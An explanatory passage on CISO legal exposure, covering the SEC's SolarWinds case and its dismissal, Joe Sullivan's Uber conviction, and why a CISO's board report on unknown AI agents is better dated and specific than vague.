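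In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, for fraud, alleging that they had overstated the company's security and played down known weaknesses. The SEC relied heavily on the contrast between a security statement on the company's website and what employees wrote internally. The statement described strong passwords and access controls, but an engineer had warned that the company's remote access set-up was "not very secure".

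In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case. He rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity counted as a failure of internal accounting controls and dismissed its claims about how the company disclosed the attack. He allowed the fraud claims based on the website statement to continue. The SEC dropped the rest on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again. Brown paid no penalty and never went to trial. The SEC added that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

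The outcome is good news for CISOs, but no court decided the central question of whether the website statement was fraudulent. The claims that survived longest concerned what the company had told the public, and failing to see an attack was not enough to sustain a claim. A CISO who approves a public claim of "complete visibility" into agents while an internal estimate shows 30 missing would create the same kind of contrast between public statements and internal records.

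Security leaders who conceal a breach can face criminal conviction. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after he hid a 2016 data breach from regulators. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

A board report that lists unknown agents could become evidence in a lawsuit, and some lawyers will want it kept vague. But a vague report gives the CISO little protection, because the security team's messages and search results would still show what the team knew. A dated report is evidence that the CISO told the board, and the minutes show what the board decided. The CISO should also ask whether the company's directors' and officers' insurance covers the CISO, since many CISOs are not formally officers, and whether the policy now excludes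 claims involving AI.
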